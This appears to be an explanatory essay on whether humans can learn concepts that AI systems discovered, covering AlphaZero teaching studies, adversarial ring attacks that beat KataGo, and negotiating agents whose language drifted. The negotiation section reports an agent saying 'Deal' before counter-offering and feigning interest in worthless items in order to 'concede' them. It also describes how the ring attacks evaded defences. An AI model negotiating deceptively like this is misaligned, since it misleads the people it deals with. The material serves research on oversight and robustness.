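In the first puzzle, the grandmaster wanted to move a bishop to a good central square. AlphaZero instead moves it two squares further along the same diagonal. Black can chase it away by advancing a pawn near the black king, and the bishop then retreats to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The position is now the same as after the grandmaster's move, except that the black pawn is one square further forward, which weakens the king's shelter. Several moves later, White can give up the queen, conventionally worth 9 points, for a knight and a bishop worth 6 together. This sacrifice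 leaves White with the better position, but it would leave White lost if the pawn were still on its old square.

In another puzzle for the same concept, AlphaZero makes a modest queen move that prepares to sacrifice a pawn in front of White's own king. Players normally keep those pawns in place to protect the king, but here the sacrifice gains space and opens the position when Black is badly placed to respond. The grandmaster called the queen move "useful" and the plan behind it "not natural". Schut and colleagues admit that it isn't obvious exactly what the two puzzles have in common. When they mapped how the concept relates to human ones, they found links to gaining space and recapturing pieces, both familiar ideas. Any novelty is in how and when AlphaZero combines these ideas.

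Another concept is moving pieces from one side of the board to the other. In one position, White's queen and rooks are lined up against a weakened black king. AlphaZero retreats the queen and regroups on the far side, whereas most players would continue the attack by capturing a pawn. The plan is slow and gives Black time to reorganise, but it is the only one that keeps White's advantage.

After teaching, scores rose for eight of the 13 concepts tested, stayed the same for three and fell for two. The 2023 version of the paper discusses a success and a failure, but the main text of the journal version discusses only the success. Some of the failures may have been due to the puzzles. According to the 2023 appendix, certain puzzles were too hard or too uninformative for people.

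### How much the players learned

Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, and call it statistically significant. That standard error looks too small. Scores rose for eight concepts, stayed the same for three and fell for two, with a net gain of 11 puzzles. The usual formula gives a standard error of at least 0.32 for such results. The average gain may still be significant, but the evidence is much weaker than the published figure suggests. If the ten scores that changed had each been equally likely to rise or fall, a split at least as uneven as eight to two would occur about 11% of the time.

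The study also had no control group of players, although the researchers did compare the student networks with students trained on random positions. A matching human control group would have studied AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated puzzles before taking the final test. Without one, the players' gains might have come from practice or from an easier second set of puzzles. The players might also have learned a general habit of distrusting the natural move, which could have improved their scores because the researchers had selected positions in which a slightly weaker AlphaZero preferred another move. Schut and colleagues accept that such priming is possible but think it less likely in top players, who look for unusual ideas anyway.

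An answer counted as correct only if it matched AlphaZero's move, so the scores measure how well the players could predict AlphaZero's moves, which is close to what an overseer would want. They measure chess skill less directly, because another move may be almost as good. Even after the lessons, the players matched AlphaZero in fewer than half of these difficult positions.

The Lichess post questions whether the players lacked the concepts. Strong players know that provoking a pawn advance can weaken a king. They may have rejected the bishop move because they didn't see the queen sacrifice many moves later, which would be a failure of calculation rather than a missing concept. This explanation fits the first puzzle well. It also matters for oversight, because studying examples can teach people an idea but can't give them AlphaZero's capacity to check thousands of continuations.

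The study cannot establish that people can learn all of AlphaZero's chess knowledge. The researchers searched only two of the network's layers, looked only for concepts that a sparse weighted sum can represent, and assumed that one concept explains each plan. The teachability filter then discarded concepts that didn't help a student network, so the grandmasters never saw the candidates most likely to be incomprehensible. The grandmasters' failures also don't establish a limit on what people can learn, because the players had about an hour with the solutions and could not try their own moves against AlphaZero to find out why it rejected them. An abstract on the website of Schut's research group at Oxford describes the work as a "preliminary human study" and a proof of concept.

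### Can people learn what a machine discovered?

Unlike a KL penalty, teaching leaves the system unchanged, so people gain understanding without making the system weaker. But it takes up the learners' time, and in this case they spent about 20 hours between them on 13 concepts.

A controlled experiment outside chess gives stronger evidence that such teaching can work. In *Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries* (2025), Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues paid 1,155 people to collect points by moving through networks of linked nodes. The best strategy was to accept early losses to reach links worth 400 points each. People tend to avoid such losses, but a reinforcement-learning program discovered the strategy after training on 1,000 networks.

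The researchers formed 30 populations, each with five successive generations of eight players. In half of the populations, three of the first eight players were machines. Later players each chose a player from the previous generation to learn from, knowing the candidates' scores but not which were machines. They copied that player's moves without receiving any explanation.

Only one of the 600 people in the all-human populations discovered the strategy unaided. In nine of the 15 mixed populations, people in every later generation still used it after the machines were gone. About 30–50% of players in the later generations of the mixed populations also described it in writing, so many of them had understood the idea and not just copied the moves. The mixed populations outscored the all-human ones by about 405 points in the first generation after the machines and 229 in the last.

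Brinkmann and colleagues' experiment has a control group, which the chess study lacks, but they designed the task so that its best strategy would be hard to find and fairly easy to pass on. That strategy can be stated in one sentence, and no one has managed that for AlphaZero's queen manoeuvres. In the researchers' simulations, machines brought a lasting benefit only when a strategy was not too hard to pass on.

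### New words for machine concepts

Schut and colleagues used examples to convey AlphaZero's concepts instead of describing them. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) argues that people will need new words for machine concepts, as chess players needed "fork" and "pin". Kim also co-wrote the chess study. The 2025 paper warns that a familiar label encourages researchers to assume that a machine's concept matches the human one. For example, if an activation roughly tracks whether a text is positive, calling it "sentiment" hides the cases in which it behaves differently.

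They consider the objection that better systems will converge on human concepts anyway, and reply that superhuman systems will widen the gap because they can do things that people cannot. But a system can also outperform people by calculating further with the same concepts, which weakens this reply. They answer a second objection, that a long description in existing words would suffice, by arguing that short words are easier to combine. English speakers can form "houseboat" because they don't have to describe a house every time they mention one.

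The method adds a new word for a concept to a language model's vocabulary. The model represents each word as a list of numbers. Training uses examples of answers that do and do not fit the concept, and it adjusts only the new word's list, so the model's behaviour changes only when someone uses the word.

Most of their tests taught human concepts to a model. To test the opposite direction, they had the model Gemma score its own answers and trained a word for whatever it scored highly. When asked for answers that were extremely "good" in this new sense, Gemma scored its answers 3.8 on average, compared with 3.2 when asked for answers that were extremely "not good". The word captured something of the model's preferences, but people could not tell from the word alone what those preferences were.

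In a follow-up, *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) asked models to define their new words. They then replaced each new word in the prompt with the model's definition and checked whether the model still behaved the same way. Across seven concepts, such as flattery and short answers, the new words moved the model an average of 92% of the way from its normal behaviour to that of the training examples. The definitions moved it 83% of the way, so they were mostly accurate. But for a word that made the model use "like" more often, the definition moved it only 32% of the way.

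Hewitt and colleagues use the term "machine-only synonyms" for words that work as definitions for models but don't make sense to people. Gemma, for example, generated "lack" as a synonym for a word it had learned from single-sentence answers. Asking Gemma for "a lack answer" cut its average response from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, and the same request cut Gemini 2.5 Flash's median response from 37 sentences to 4. Both models had learned from human text, so even that training does not guarantee that a model uses an ordinary English word the way its readers understand it.

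More recent work on chess has returned to existing vocabulary. Press and Golubev (2026), in *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs*, tested whether the ideas in a language model's explanation of a move also applied to new positions. Leading models did poorly, often describing surface features of the board. The paper's method, BinProp, has the model look for properties that appear after one move but not the alternative, much as Schut and colleagues contrasted preferred and rejected lines. It nearly tripled the average score without further training and found useful concepts in Go, draughts and shogi.

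That score is automatic, though, and does not measure whether a player learns anything. The computer scientist Donald Michie proposed a stricter standard, "ultra-strong" machine learning. A system meets it only if people who learn from its explanations perform better than they could by studying the data alone (*The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, 2026). *Ultra Strong Machine Learning* (2025) applied this standard to a strategy for choosing the most informative examples to learn from. Some participants practised on electrical circuits on their own, some with explanations that a language model had helped to generate, and some with short explanations by experts. They then tried two new kinds of problem with a similar structure. The generated explanations were not yet good enough to teach people the strategy.

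## Go and Hex: human concepts learned late or only in part

The chess studies never compared a self-taught network with an otherwise identical one trained on human games. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) made that comparison for Go, but it compared the networks' predictions and playing strength, not their internal concepts.

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid, and each tries to surround more territory than the other. The empty points next to a connected group of stones are its liberties, and a player captures an enemy group by filling all of them.

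### The same network with and without human games

The self-taught program was AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's predecessor. It learned through the same cycle of search and self-play, playing 4.9 million games against itself in three days. The researchers trained a second network of the same design to predict people's moves in amateur games from the online server KGS. They tested both networks, and a larger version of AlphaGo Zero that had trained for 40 days, on professional games.

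| Network | Ranked the professional's move first | Error in predicting the winner |
|---|---|---|
| Human games, 20 blocks | 54.3% | 0.207 |
| Self-play, 20 blocks | 49.0% | 0.177 |
| Self-play, 40 blocks | 51.3% | 0.180 |

The human-trained network was better at predicting human moves, but the self-taught program played better and beat the human-trained player within the first 24 hours of its training. A larger version of the self-taught program later won 89 of 100 games against AlphaGo Master, which used the same kind of network and search but had started from human games and also used handwritten features.

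AlphaGo Zero was also better than the human-trained network at predicting who would win the professional games. Silver and colleagues state the opposite in their text, but their table shows a larger error for the human-trained network. They gave predicting results only a hundredth of the usual weight when they trained that network, so the difference may not be due to the human games.

The researchers suggest that AlphaGo Zero may have learned a strategy "qualitatively different to human play". A gap of about five percentage points in move prediction is weak support for this, because the human-trained network was trained to predict human moves, whereas AlphaGo Zero was trained without any and still ranked the professional's choice first in about half the positions. The larger version of AlphaGo Zero was stronger and matched professionals' moves slightly more often. It differed in both size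 and training time, so this doesn't show that strength brings a network closer to people, but it does count against a steady drift away from them.

### Ladders

AlphaGo Zero's play also went through stages a Go teacher would recognise. After three hours of training it concentrated on capturing stones, as beginners do. By 19 hours its play took account of territory and of which groups could survive. It rediscovered standard corner sequences that professionals use, and eventually played new variations more often.

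AlphaGo Zero understood ladders "much later in training" than other basic ideas. A ladder is a chase in which the attacker repeatedly leaves a group with one liberty. The defender extends the group to gain a second liberty, the attacker fills one of the two, and the pattern zigzags across the board. The defender usually escapes only if a friendly stone already lies in the path, perhaps 15 rows away. Human beginners learn ladders early because every move is forced and they need only follow the diagonal.

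Silver and colleagues call this surprising but don't explain it. The network's design may be part of the reason. As in AlphaZero's chess network, information spreads only a short way in each block, and it takes about nine blocks to cross the Go board. The search also has to follow a long line of forced moves before it reaches the capture or the escape. An idea that is simple for people can therefore be hard for this kind of system to learn.

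More self-play did not always solve the problem. ELF OpenGo, an open reimplementation of AlphaZero, won all 20 of its games against four leading professionals, yet it often mishandled ladders, according to *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (2025). David Wu, who introduced KataGo in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (2019), gave its network an input that marks the stones a ladder can capture, rather than relying on self-play to teach it ladders.

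### Hex: search before representation

In Hex, players place stones on a board of hexagonal cells, and each tries to connect two opposite sides. A basic concept is the bridge, two stones of one player with two empty cells between them. If the opponent takes one of the cells, the player can take the other, so the stones are effectively connected.

In 2022, researchers tested AlphaZero-style Hex programs for human concepts in two ways. They used probes to find out whether the network represented a concept, and they set up positions to test whether the program acted on it. The two tests gave different results during training because the tree search found concepts before the network learned to represent them.

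This order makes sense because the network learns by predicting the search's choices. A probe of the network can therefore miss a concept that already guides the program's play, and an overseer who examined only the network would underestimate what the whole program could do.

The final layers best encoded concepts about short-term planning near the end of the game, while the middle layers best encoded those about long-term planning. In chess, by contrast, most probe scores levelled off about halfway through AlphaZero's network.

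### A superhuman program that misjudges rings

One of the most basic judgements in Go is whether a group is alive, meaning that its owner can always prevent its capture. A group usually lives by enclosing two separate empty spaces. The opponent cannot fill both at once, so the group always keeps a liberty.

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) found that KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program, gets this judgement badly wrong when a group forms a ring. The researchers trained an adversary program solely to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. During its search, the adversary could use KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. Its training used about 14% as much computing power as KataGo's.

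The adversary first builds a small group that looks dead and lets KataGo surround it. KataGo's surrounding stones form a ring, which the adversary then slowly encircles from outside and captures. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. The researchers thought that someone who had played for only a few months might have found the saving move in the game they analysed in most detail.

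The adversary won all 1,000 games when KataGo played without search. When KataGo used 4,096 simulations per move, which makes it much stronger than any person, the adversary still won 97.3% of games. When KataGo used 10 million, the adversary won 72% of 50 games. The researchers also gave KataGo a billion simulations to find a saving move in five positions from games it had lost, and it chose a losing move every time.

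The adversary loses to amateurs and ranked at about novice level on KGS. It therefore beats KataGo by exploiting a specific weakness.

People can exploit the same weakness. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the method from the adversary's games and won 14 of 15 games against the strongest program on KGS, without help from a computer. He also won after giving that program nine extra stones at the start, normally a hopeless handicap. Other players have since repeated the attack on several Go programs. The adversary learned without human examples. The expert found no consistent strategy in its wins from early in training, but its final strategy was clear enough for people to copy.

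Wang and colleagues also checked whether the ring itself caused the error. They made pairs of positions that differed by one or two stones, so that one contained a ring and the other did not. The best next move and the status and liberties of every group were the same in both positions, but many versions of KataGo evaluated the two very differently.

The paired positions differed most clearly in a few of the 256 sets of activations in layer 26 of KataGo's network. Training KataGo on ring positions changed the same sets. So the network represents something about rings but uses that information incorrectly. A probe for living groups could easily miss this problem if tested on ordinary games, where rings are rare.

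### Later defences

From December 2022, Wu started 0.08% of KataGo's self-play games from handwritten ring positions. This stopped the original adversary, which won none of 50 games against a version of KataGo from May 2023. But when Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further, it began to win again with a slightly different ring.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested later versions of KataGo and two other defences. One defence alternated for nine rounds between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it. The other replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board, with a transformer. Wu had suspected that convolutional networks learn a local test for living groups that fails on large ones.

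| Program under attack | Simulations per move | Win rate of a newly trained ring attack |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, no defence | 4,096 | 97% |
| Handwritten positions, May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% |
| Handwritten positions, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| More positions, including some from newer attacks, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

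The defences did make attacks harder. After the nine rounds, a new adversary trained with less than 5% of the defender's computing power won 81% of games when the defender used 512 simulations per move, but only 4% when it used 4,096. KataGo had learned to handle particular rings without learning the general rule, and the new attacks relied on variations that make little difference to a human player, such as a larger ring or a smaller group inside it.

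Tseng and colleagues also found a different failure, involving the Go rule that forbids moves that repeat an earlier position. Another adversary induced KataGo to give up two stones where this rule then prevented it from recapturing. The attack won 91% of games against the December 2023 version at 512 simulations per move. KataGo's network receives an input that marks moves forbidden by this rule, so even a concept that a programmer supplies directly may not guide play when it matters.

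### Is the lack of human data to blame?

KataGo does not imitate human games, but its training uses more human knowledge than AlphaGo Zero's did. Besides the handwritten inputs and ring positions, Wu gave the network extra things to predict, such as which player will own each point at the end of the game. These additions are unlikely to have caused KataGo's weakness to ring attacks, because ELF OpenGo and Leela Zero, which follow AlphaZero's method more closely, are also vulnerable.

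Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play causes the weakness. A program that only plays copies of itself has little incentive to explore strategies outside its own style, so it can learn a test for living groups that works in its own games but fails elsewhere. The transformer result supports this explanation because it rules out convolutional networks as the sole cause. However, the transformer also learned by self-play, so the weakness could still come from deep learning more generally.

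A direct test would be to attack a strong network trained on human games. Imitating people might not help, because rings are rare in normal human play. People handle an unfamiliar ring by tracing which stones are connected and counting the liberties, a rule that works for any shape, but game records contain only their moves and not the rule.

### What the convergence hypotheses predict

The Go results are relevant to two theories of why an AI system might learn human concepts without human data. One is the natural abstraction hypothesis, associated with the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth. It starts from the observation that most details of a system don't affect things far away. For instance, you can predict how a gas will push on a piston from its temperature and pressure, without knowing the position of every molecule. Different learners should therefore find roughly the same useful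 summaries, and these should include many human concepts.

Whether a group is alive is a summary of this kind, because the rest of the board depends heavily on the group's survival and much less on how its stones are arranged. The hypothesis therefore predicts that a self-taught Go program will learn the concept. KataGo appears to have done so in ordinary positions, but the ring attacks show that a useful summary can match the human concept in almost every position a program encounters and still be a different concept.

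The Platonic Representation Hypothesis of Huh and colleagues is the other theory. On the formal version given in *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity* (2026), images, text and other observations all come from one hidden set of events, and learning works backwards from the observations to those events. In Huh and colleagues' idealised account, the similarity between a network's representations of two events a and b comes to match their pointwise mutual information:

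PMI(a, b) = log( P(a, b) / (P(a) · P(b)) )

Pointwise mutual information (PMI) is zero if two events are independent and positive if they occur together more often than they would by chance. If each event has a probability of 0.1 and they occur together with a probability of 0.05, the PMI is log 5, or about 1.6. Photographs and captions reflect the same events in the world, so networks trained on either should learn similar relationships.

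A self-play program is different because it creates its own data. People and KataGo play by the same rules, but their own choices determine which positions they see and how often. On this account, they should represent the game similarly where their experience overlaps, but not necessarily in positions that almost never occur in the program's own games.

Self-taught networks can also share the same mistake. Without further training, the adversary trained to beat KataGo won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, programs that even the best human players almost never beat. McGrath and colleagues found similar results in the two AlphaZero chess runs they probed, but those similarities could include shared mistakes.

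### Recent tests and criticisms

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* reported that similarity scores were inflated, and recent work has challenged the Platonic hypothesis on several other grounds. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) notes that the link between a model's performance and its similarity to other models appears only when similarity is measured by the overlap between the models' nearest neighbours.

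*The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) objects that Huh and colleagues never make clear what networks are converging to. A probability distribution over events is a fact about the world, not a representation, so a network's representations could not come to match it. The paper defends the weaker claim that different kinds of learned representation share some structure of meaning, without assuming an ideal representation behind them.

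*Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) turns the hypothesis into a test using human brain activity. If better models approach an ideal representation of reality, and brains share it, then the factors that improve models should also make their activations correspond more closely to brain activity. But language models learn from human text, so even a clear positive result could reflect that text and would provide little evidence about a program like AlphaGo Zero.

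*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises a more basic, philosophical objection, arguing that measures of similarity cannot solve the disjunction problem. Suppose something in an animal's brain becomes active whenever the animal sees a horse, and also when it sees a cow on a dark night. Correlation alone cannot settle whether the activity represents "horse", with occasional mistakes, or "horse or cow on a dark night". Similarly, KataGo's activations that track living groups in ordinary games might represent "alive" or "alive or part of a ring". A probe trained on those games would score equally well either way.

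The paper suggests that researchers may need to study representations by looking at how a system uses them in a task. Wang and colleagues' paired positions do this by separating two properties that normally go together, so the program's response shows which one it relies on. But a researcher has to suspect which difference matters before building such a pair. Players, including professionals, had used KataGo for years, but the ring weakness came to light only after an adversary trained to beat KataGo found it.

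## Negotiating agents that stopped using ordinary English

Unlike a Go program, a negotiating program has to make itself understood to succeed, but only by its partner. If the partner is another program, their messages can drift away from the English they started with. This happened in 2017, when researchers at Facebook and Georgia Tech let two negotiating programs learn from each other.

### Imitation first, then rewards

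In *Deal or No Deal?*, Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017) built agents for a game in which two players divide five to seven books, hats and balls. Each player has private values for the items, which total 10 points. Some items are worth something to both players, so they can't both score 10. They bargain by typing messages. When one of them marks the deal as done, each separately enters the division they think they agreed on, and both score zero if the entries conflict. After ten turns they may also give up, and both score zero.

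The researchers paid people online to play and collected 5,808 dialogues. They then trained a neural network to imitate the players by predicting the next word from one player's values and the conversation so far. The network wrote fluent English but gave in too easily.

Reinforcement learning was meant to make it bargain better. The agent negotiated with a partner model, and after each dialogue the training algorithm adjusted the probability of every word the agent had written. The adjustment for the word at position t, in a dialogue of T words, was proportional to

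γ^(T−t) · (r − μ)

Here r is the agent's score, μ is its average score so far, and γ is 0.95, so later words count for more. Suppose the agent scores 8 when its average is 6. The last word gets a weight of 2, and a word 20 places earlier gets about 0.7. Both become more likely, whether or not they helped win the deal.

The researchers also tried having the agent plan during play. It drafted ten possible messages, simulated five continuations of the conversation for each, and sent the message with the best expected score.

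### What held the English in place

In the main experiments, only one agent learned. Its partner was a fixed copy of the imitation model, because updating both agents "led to divergence from human language". After every four reinforcement-learning updates, the researchers gave the learning agent one update on the human dialogues.

A fixed partner discourages drift because it can interpret only the English it learned from people. If the agent started writing "ball ball ball" to ask for three balls, the partner would probably misread it and the agent's score would fall. A partner that is also learning can adapt to the new usage, so the change doesn't lower the pair's scores. Such changes start easily because the training rule credits every word in a successful dialogue, even words that didn't help. Over enough dialogues this accidental credit should cancel out, but a chance habit can last if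 the partner adapts to it first.

Lewis and colleagues did not test the fixed partner and the imitation updates separately, so we can't tell from their results which mattered more. They measured how closely the final agent's language resembled people's by calculating its perplexity on human-written messages. A perplexity of 5 means that the model is as uncertain about the next word as if it were choosing among five equally likely ones. Perplexity was only slightly higher for the reinforcement-learning model (5.86) than for the imitation model (5.47). The researchers note that even this difference may reflect different bargaining choices more than worse English.

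### Scores against people

The researchers then had the agents negotiate with people and told those people that their partners were human. Few of them seemed to realize that they were negotiating with an agent. The table lists the agent's score first, then the person's.

| Agent | Dialogues ending in a deal | Average score, counting failures as 0 | Average score in completed deals |
|---|---|---|---|
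| Imitation | 76.5% | 4.7 v. 5.8 | 6.2 v. 7.6 |
| Reinforcement learning | 67.3% | 4.3 v. 5.0 | 6.4 v. 7.5 |
| Imitation with planning | 72.1% | 5.2 v. 5.4 | 7.1 v. 7.4 |
| Reinforcement learning with planning | 57.2% | 4.6 v. 4.2 | 8.0 v. 7.1 |

Lewis and colleagues report that reinforcement learning beat imitation in negotiations with people, which is true only if failed negotiations are excluded. With failed negotiations included, the agent trained by reinforcement learning scored 4.3 and the imitation agent 4.7. When the trained agent also planned ahead, it outscored its human partners, but 42.8% of its dialogues ended without a deal, which left both sides with nothing.

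The same agent had reached a deal in 94.4% of its dialogues with the imitation model and averaged 8.3 points. So the fixed imitation model kept the agent's English readable but poorly predicted how people react. The agent often rephrased the same demand turn after turn, which worked on the imitation model but annoyed people.

Some of the agent's ordinary English also became misleading, so readers could understand its sentences but couldn't tell from them what it was going to do. The agent would open with "I agree" or "Deal" and then make a counter-offer. In the human dialogues, those words usually came at the end, and partners seldom replied to them with further bargaining. The researchers suspect that the agent had learned to use the words to discourage further bargaining. The agent also showed interest in items that were worthless to it so that it could later "concede" them.

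### The "secret language" story

Facebook announced the work in June 2017, released the code and explained why one agent had to stay fixed. About six weeks later, newspapers around the world reported that the company had shut down two bots for inventing a secret language. The fact-checking site BOOM traced much of the Indian coverage to a news agency that cited Tech Times. Tech Times had cited Inquisitr, which had used selected parts of a July article in Co.Design.

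Mike Lewis, the paper's first author, told Snopes, "There was no panic, and the project hasn't been shut down." In some early experiments, the team had rewarded the agents only for reaching their goals, and the agents began using words in ways that people wouldn't. The team wanted bots that could talk to people, so it stopped those experiments and added training that kept the English correct. The headlines were right that Facebook had stopped something, but wrong about what it had stopped and why. The Independent was among the newspapers with a "shut down" headline, although its article reported that nobody had panicked.

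Some corrections were also inaccurate. The Register's *Facebook pulls plug on language-inventing chatbots?* (2017) attributed the nonsense to a software bug, but according to the researchers, the program did what they had rewarded it for, which did not include using English.

It is less clear whether the agents had a language at all. Dhruv Batra, another of the researchers, suggested that repeating a word five times might be a request for five copies of an item. Kahn (2026), in *In Moltbook hysteria, former top Facebook researcher sees echoes of 2017 panic*, treats the messages as this kind of efficient shorthand and translates one as "I'll have three, and you have everything else".

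The best-known transcript gives only weak support for that reading. Language Log's *balls have zero to me to me to me to me* reproduces its twelve messages from The Atlantic. All six messages from the agent labelled Alice follow one pattern, repeating "to me" seven or eight times. The longer ones run to 20 words, while people playing the game averaged 7.6 words a turn, so this is hardly shorthand. The linguist who wrote the post compared the output to the loops that Google Translate produced when given nonsense. But a Facebook spokesperson told The Atlantic that conversations like this sometimes still ended in a deal. The repetition may have carried information, or the agents may have settled the deal despite it, and the paper contains no test that would distinguish these explanations.

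### Why the reward does not select the human code

A much smaller game shows why a shared reward can leave the choice of language open. A sender sees one of four objects: a red circle, a red square, a blue circle or a blue square. It sends two symbols, each A or B, to a receiver, which guesses the object. Both agents score 1 if the guess is right and 0 otherwise.

Four messages are possible (AA, AB, BA and BB), so there are 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 one-to-one codes. Suppose people already use a code in which the first symbol gives the colour and the second gives the shape. The table compares it with two others.

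| Object | Human code | Relabelled code | Context-dependent code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red circle | AA | BB | AA |
| Red square | AB | AB | BB |
| Blue circle | BA | BA | AB |
| Blue square | BB | AA | BA |

The relabelled code is still compositional, which means that a message combines the separate meanings of its symbols. The first symbol gives the shape and the second gives the colour. Eight of the 24 codes are compositional, because there are two choices each for which symbol gives the colour, which letter means red and which letter means circle. In each of the other 16, one symbol has no fixed meaning. In the context-dependent code, for example, A as the second symbol means red if the first symbol is A and blue if it is B.

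All 24 codes earn the full reward once the receiver has learned them. Write f(o) for the message that the sender uses for object o, and g(m) for the receiver's guess on seeing message m. The average reward is the share of objects for which

g(f(o)) = o

Now shuffle the messages by any rule s, so that the sender uses s(f(o)), and let the receiver undo the shuffle before guessing. Its guess is

g(s⁻¹(s(f(o)))) = g(f(o))

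which is the same as before. The reward is therefore identical for every relabelling and cannot favour the human code. Something else has to choose among them, such as the networks' design or the random numbers they started from.

As in the lever game, this freedom makes it harder for outsiders to coordinate with a trained pair. If two separately trained pairs each settle on one of the 24 codes at random, a sender from one pair and a receiver from the other will agree on one object in four on average, which is no better than guessing.

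Fixing the receiver on the human code breaks the tie, because only one of the 24 sender codes then scores 1. The relabelled code scores 0.5. The fixed partner in the Facebook experiments works the same way, and a KL penalty would also break the tie.

The number of possible codes doesn't by itself predict that agents will abandon a human code they already share. With four objects and only four messages, any change causes mistakes until the partner adapts. English has many spare messages, so two agents can start to use and understand a new phrase while the old one still works, and they can drift without ever losing reward. Spare messages also increase the number of possible codes. With 64 messages for the same four objects, there are more than 15 million one-to-one codes.

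### Restricting memory and vocabulary

Batra also worked on *Natural Language Does Not Emerge 'Naturally' in Multi-Agent Dialog* (Kottur, Moura and colleagues, 2017), which describes an experiment with agents that began with no human language. The experiment used 64 objects, each with one of four colours, four shapes and four styles. An answerer agent saw an object, and a questioner agent had to find out two of its attributes, such as colour and shape. They exchanged single symbols with no preset meaning over two rounds of question and answer, and received the same reward.

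The researchers trained the agents on about 80% of the objects and tested them on the rest. The agents scored 100% on the training objects under all three sets of restrictions, but their scores on the new objects differed greatly from one set to another.

| Symbols available | Answerer's memory | Both attributes correct on new objects |
|---|---|---|
| 64 for questions, 64 for answers | Yes | 25.6% |
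| 3 for questions, 12 for answers | Yes | 38.5% |
| 3 for questions, 4 for answers | No | 74.4% |

With 64 symbols, the answerer mostly ignored the questions and used its two answers together as a code for the whole object. Red filled triangles, for example, might be "14, 31" or "40, 1". The questioner had memorised which object each code stood for, but had learned no codes for new objects.

When the agents had three question symbols and twelve answer symbols, the questioner named the whole task with its first symbol, and the answerer's two replies jointly identified a pair of values. As in the context-dependent code above, the second reply meant nothing without the first. The agents did not develop the human-like code for which these vocabulary sizes seem ideal, with one question for each attribute and one answer for each value.

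A compositional code appeared only when the researchers cut the number of answer symbols to four and erased the answerer's memory between rounds. Because the answerer could not tell the rounds apart, it had to use each symbol consistently. The questioner always used one symbol to ask for the shape, another for the colour and a third for the style. A person could learn this code from a table of three questions and twelve answers.

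Kottur and colleagues conclude that a compositional language is one of several optimal solutions and that agents tend to find the others. Their remedy makes the others impossible, but an agent without memory cannot hold much of a conversation. The researchers also changed memory and vocabulary together, so the experiment doesn't show whether either restriction alone would have been enough. The test was small, too. The percentages are consistent with 78 questions, six about each of 13 new objects.

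Invented codes can also lack other regularities of human language. In *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language*, Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman (2020) cite a finding that these codes break Zipf's law of abbreviation, the tendency of human languages to give frequent words short forms. They also classify types of language drift and compare ways of preventing it in captioning games.

### Symbols that need not name objects

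In Kottur and colleagues' game, the researchers supplied the attributes, so the agents started with human categories. Agents that look at pictures could divide up the world differently from people. Researchers usually test this with a referential game, in which a sender describes a target and a receiver picks it out. *Towards More Human-like AI Communication* (Brandizzi, 2023) traces this kind of game to the philosopher David Lewis's 1969 work.

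Bouchacourt and Baroni (2018), in *How agents see things*, gave a sender and a receiver the same two photographs of different things, such as a beaver and a bayonet. The sender chose one of 100 symbols to indicate the target photograph, and both agents scored if the receiver picked it. A symbol that reliably picks out beavers may not mean "beaver". The photographs had first passed through a network trained to sort images into human categories, so the agents' input already contained those categories.

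To see whether the agents preserved the similarities between input images, the researchers measured how similar each agent's activations were for every pair of images. They then compared these similarities between the agents and with the input. After successful training, the sender's similarities correlated with the receiver's at 0.98, but both correlated with the input's at only 0.33. Two avocado photographs that were similar in the input had dissimilar activations in the sender, while a cabin in a field and a telephone had nearly identical ones.

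The researchers then replaced the images with random numbers. Agents trained on photographs still succeeded 95% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. A harder version of the game, in which the receiver saw a different photograph of the same kind of thing, was meant to make the agents use concepts. Agents trained on that version still succeeded 87% of the time with random numbers.

The agents can succeed on noise because the sender only has to indicate which of two inputs is the target. It can compare them on some low-level property and send a symbol that means "the one with more of it". When the researchers swapped the target in pairs of noise inputs, the sender's preferred symbol changed in more than 99% of them. The agents may still have used concepts in some photographs, but their success on noise means that success at the game isn't enough to infer what a symbol means. The two agents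 also illustrate how networks can closely resemble each other without sharing human categories.

A simple game may be part of the cause. *The emergence of visual semantics through communication games*, a 2021 study of the same problem, notes that agents can win by assigning codes to low-level image content. It examines whether changing the game and the agents' visual system encourages more meaningful messages. In its game, the receiver has to find the target among 128 images, so comparing two inputs doesn't help.

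### Selfish and prosocial negotiators

In all these games both agents gain when the receiver understands, but in a negotiation a player may do better by hiding what it wants. In *Emergent Communication through Negotiation*, Cao, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018) adapted the Facebook game to see what happens when agents learn it without human dialogues. Their agents divided peppers, cherries and strawberries. Selfish agents received the value of their own share, and prosocial agents received the total value of both shares.

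Some agents could see each other's proposed divisions, which became binding if the other side accepted. Others could communicate only through strings of symbols, which had no set meaning, carried no penalty to send and were not binding. Economists call such messages cheap talk.

Selfish agents did not use the free channel to communicate. They mostly repeated a single symbol and achieved 75% of the best possible joint value, compared with 77% when they could not communicate. When they could see proposals, they could bargain, and they divided the items roughly fairly. Prosocial agents achieved 99% with the free channel and 95% without it. Game theory predicts this difference, because a listener has no reason to believe cheap talk from someone whose interests conflict too much with its own.

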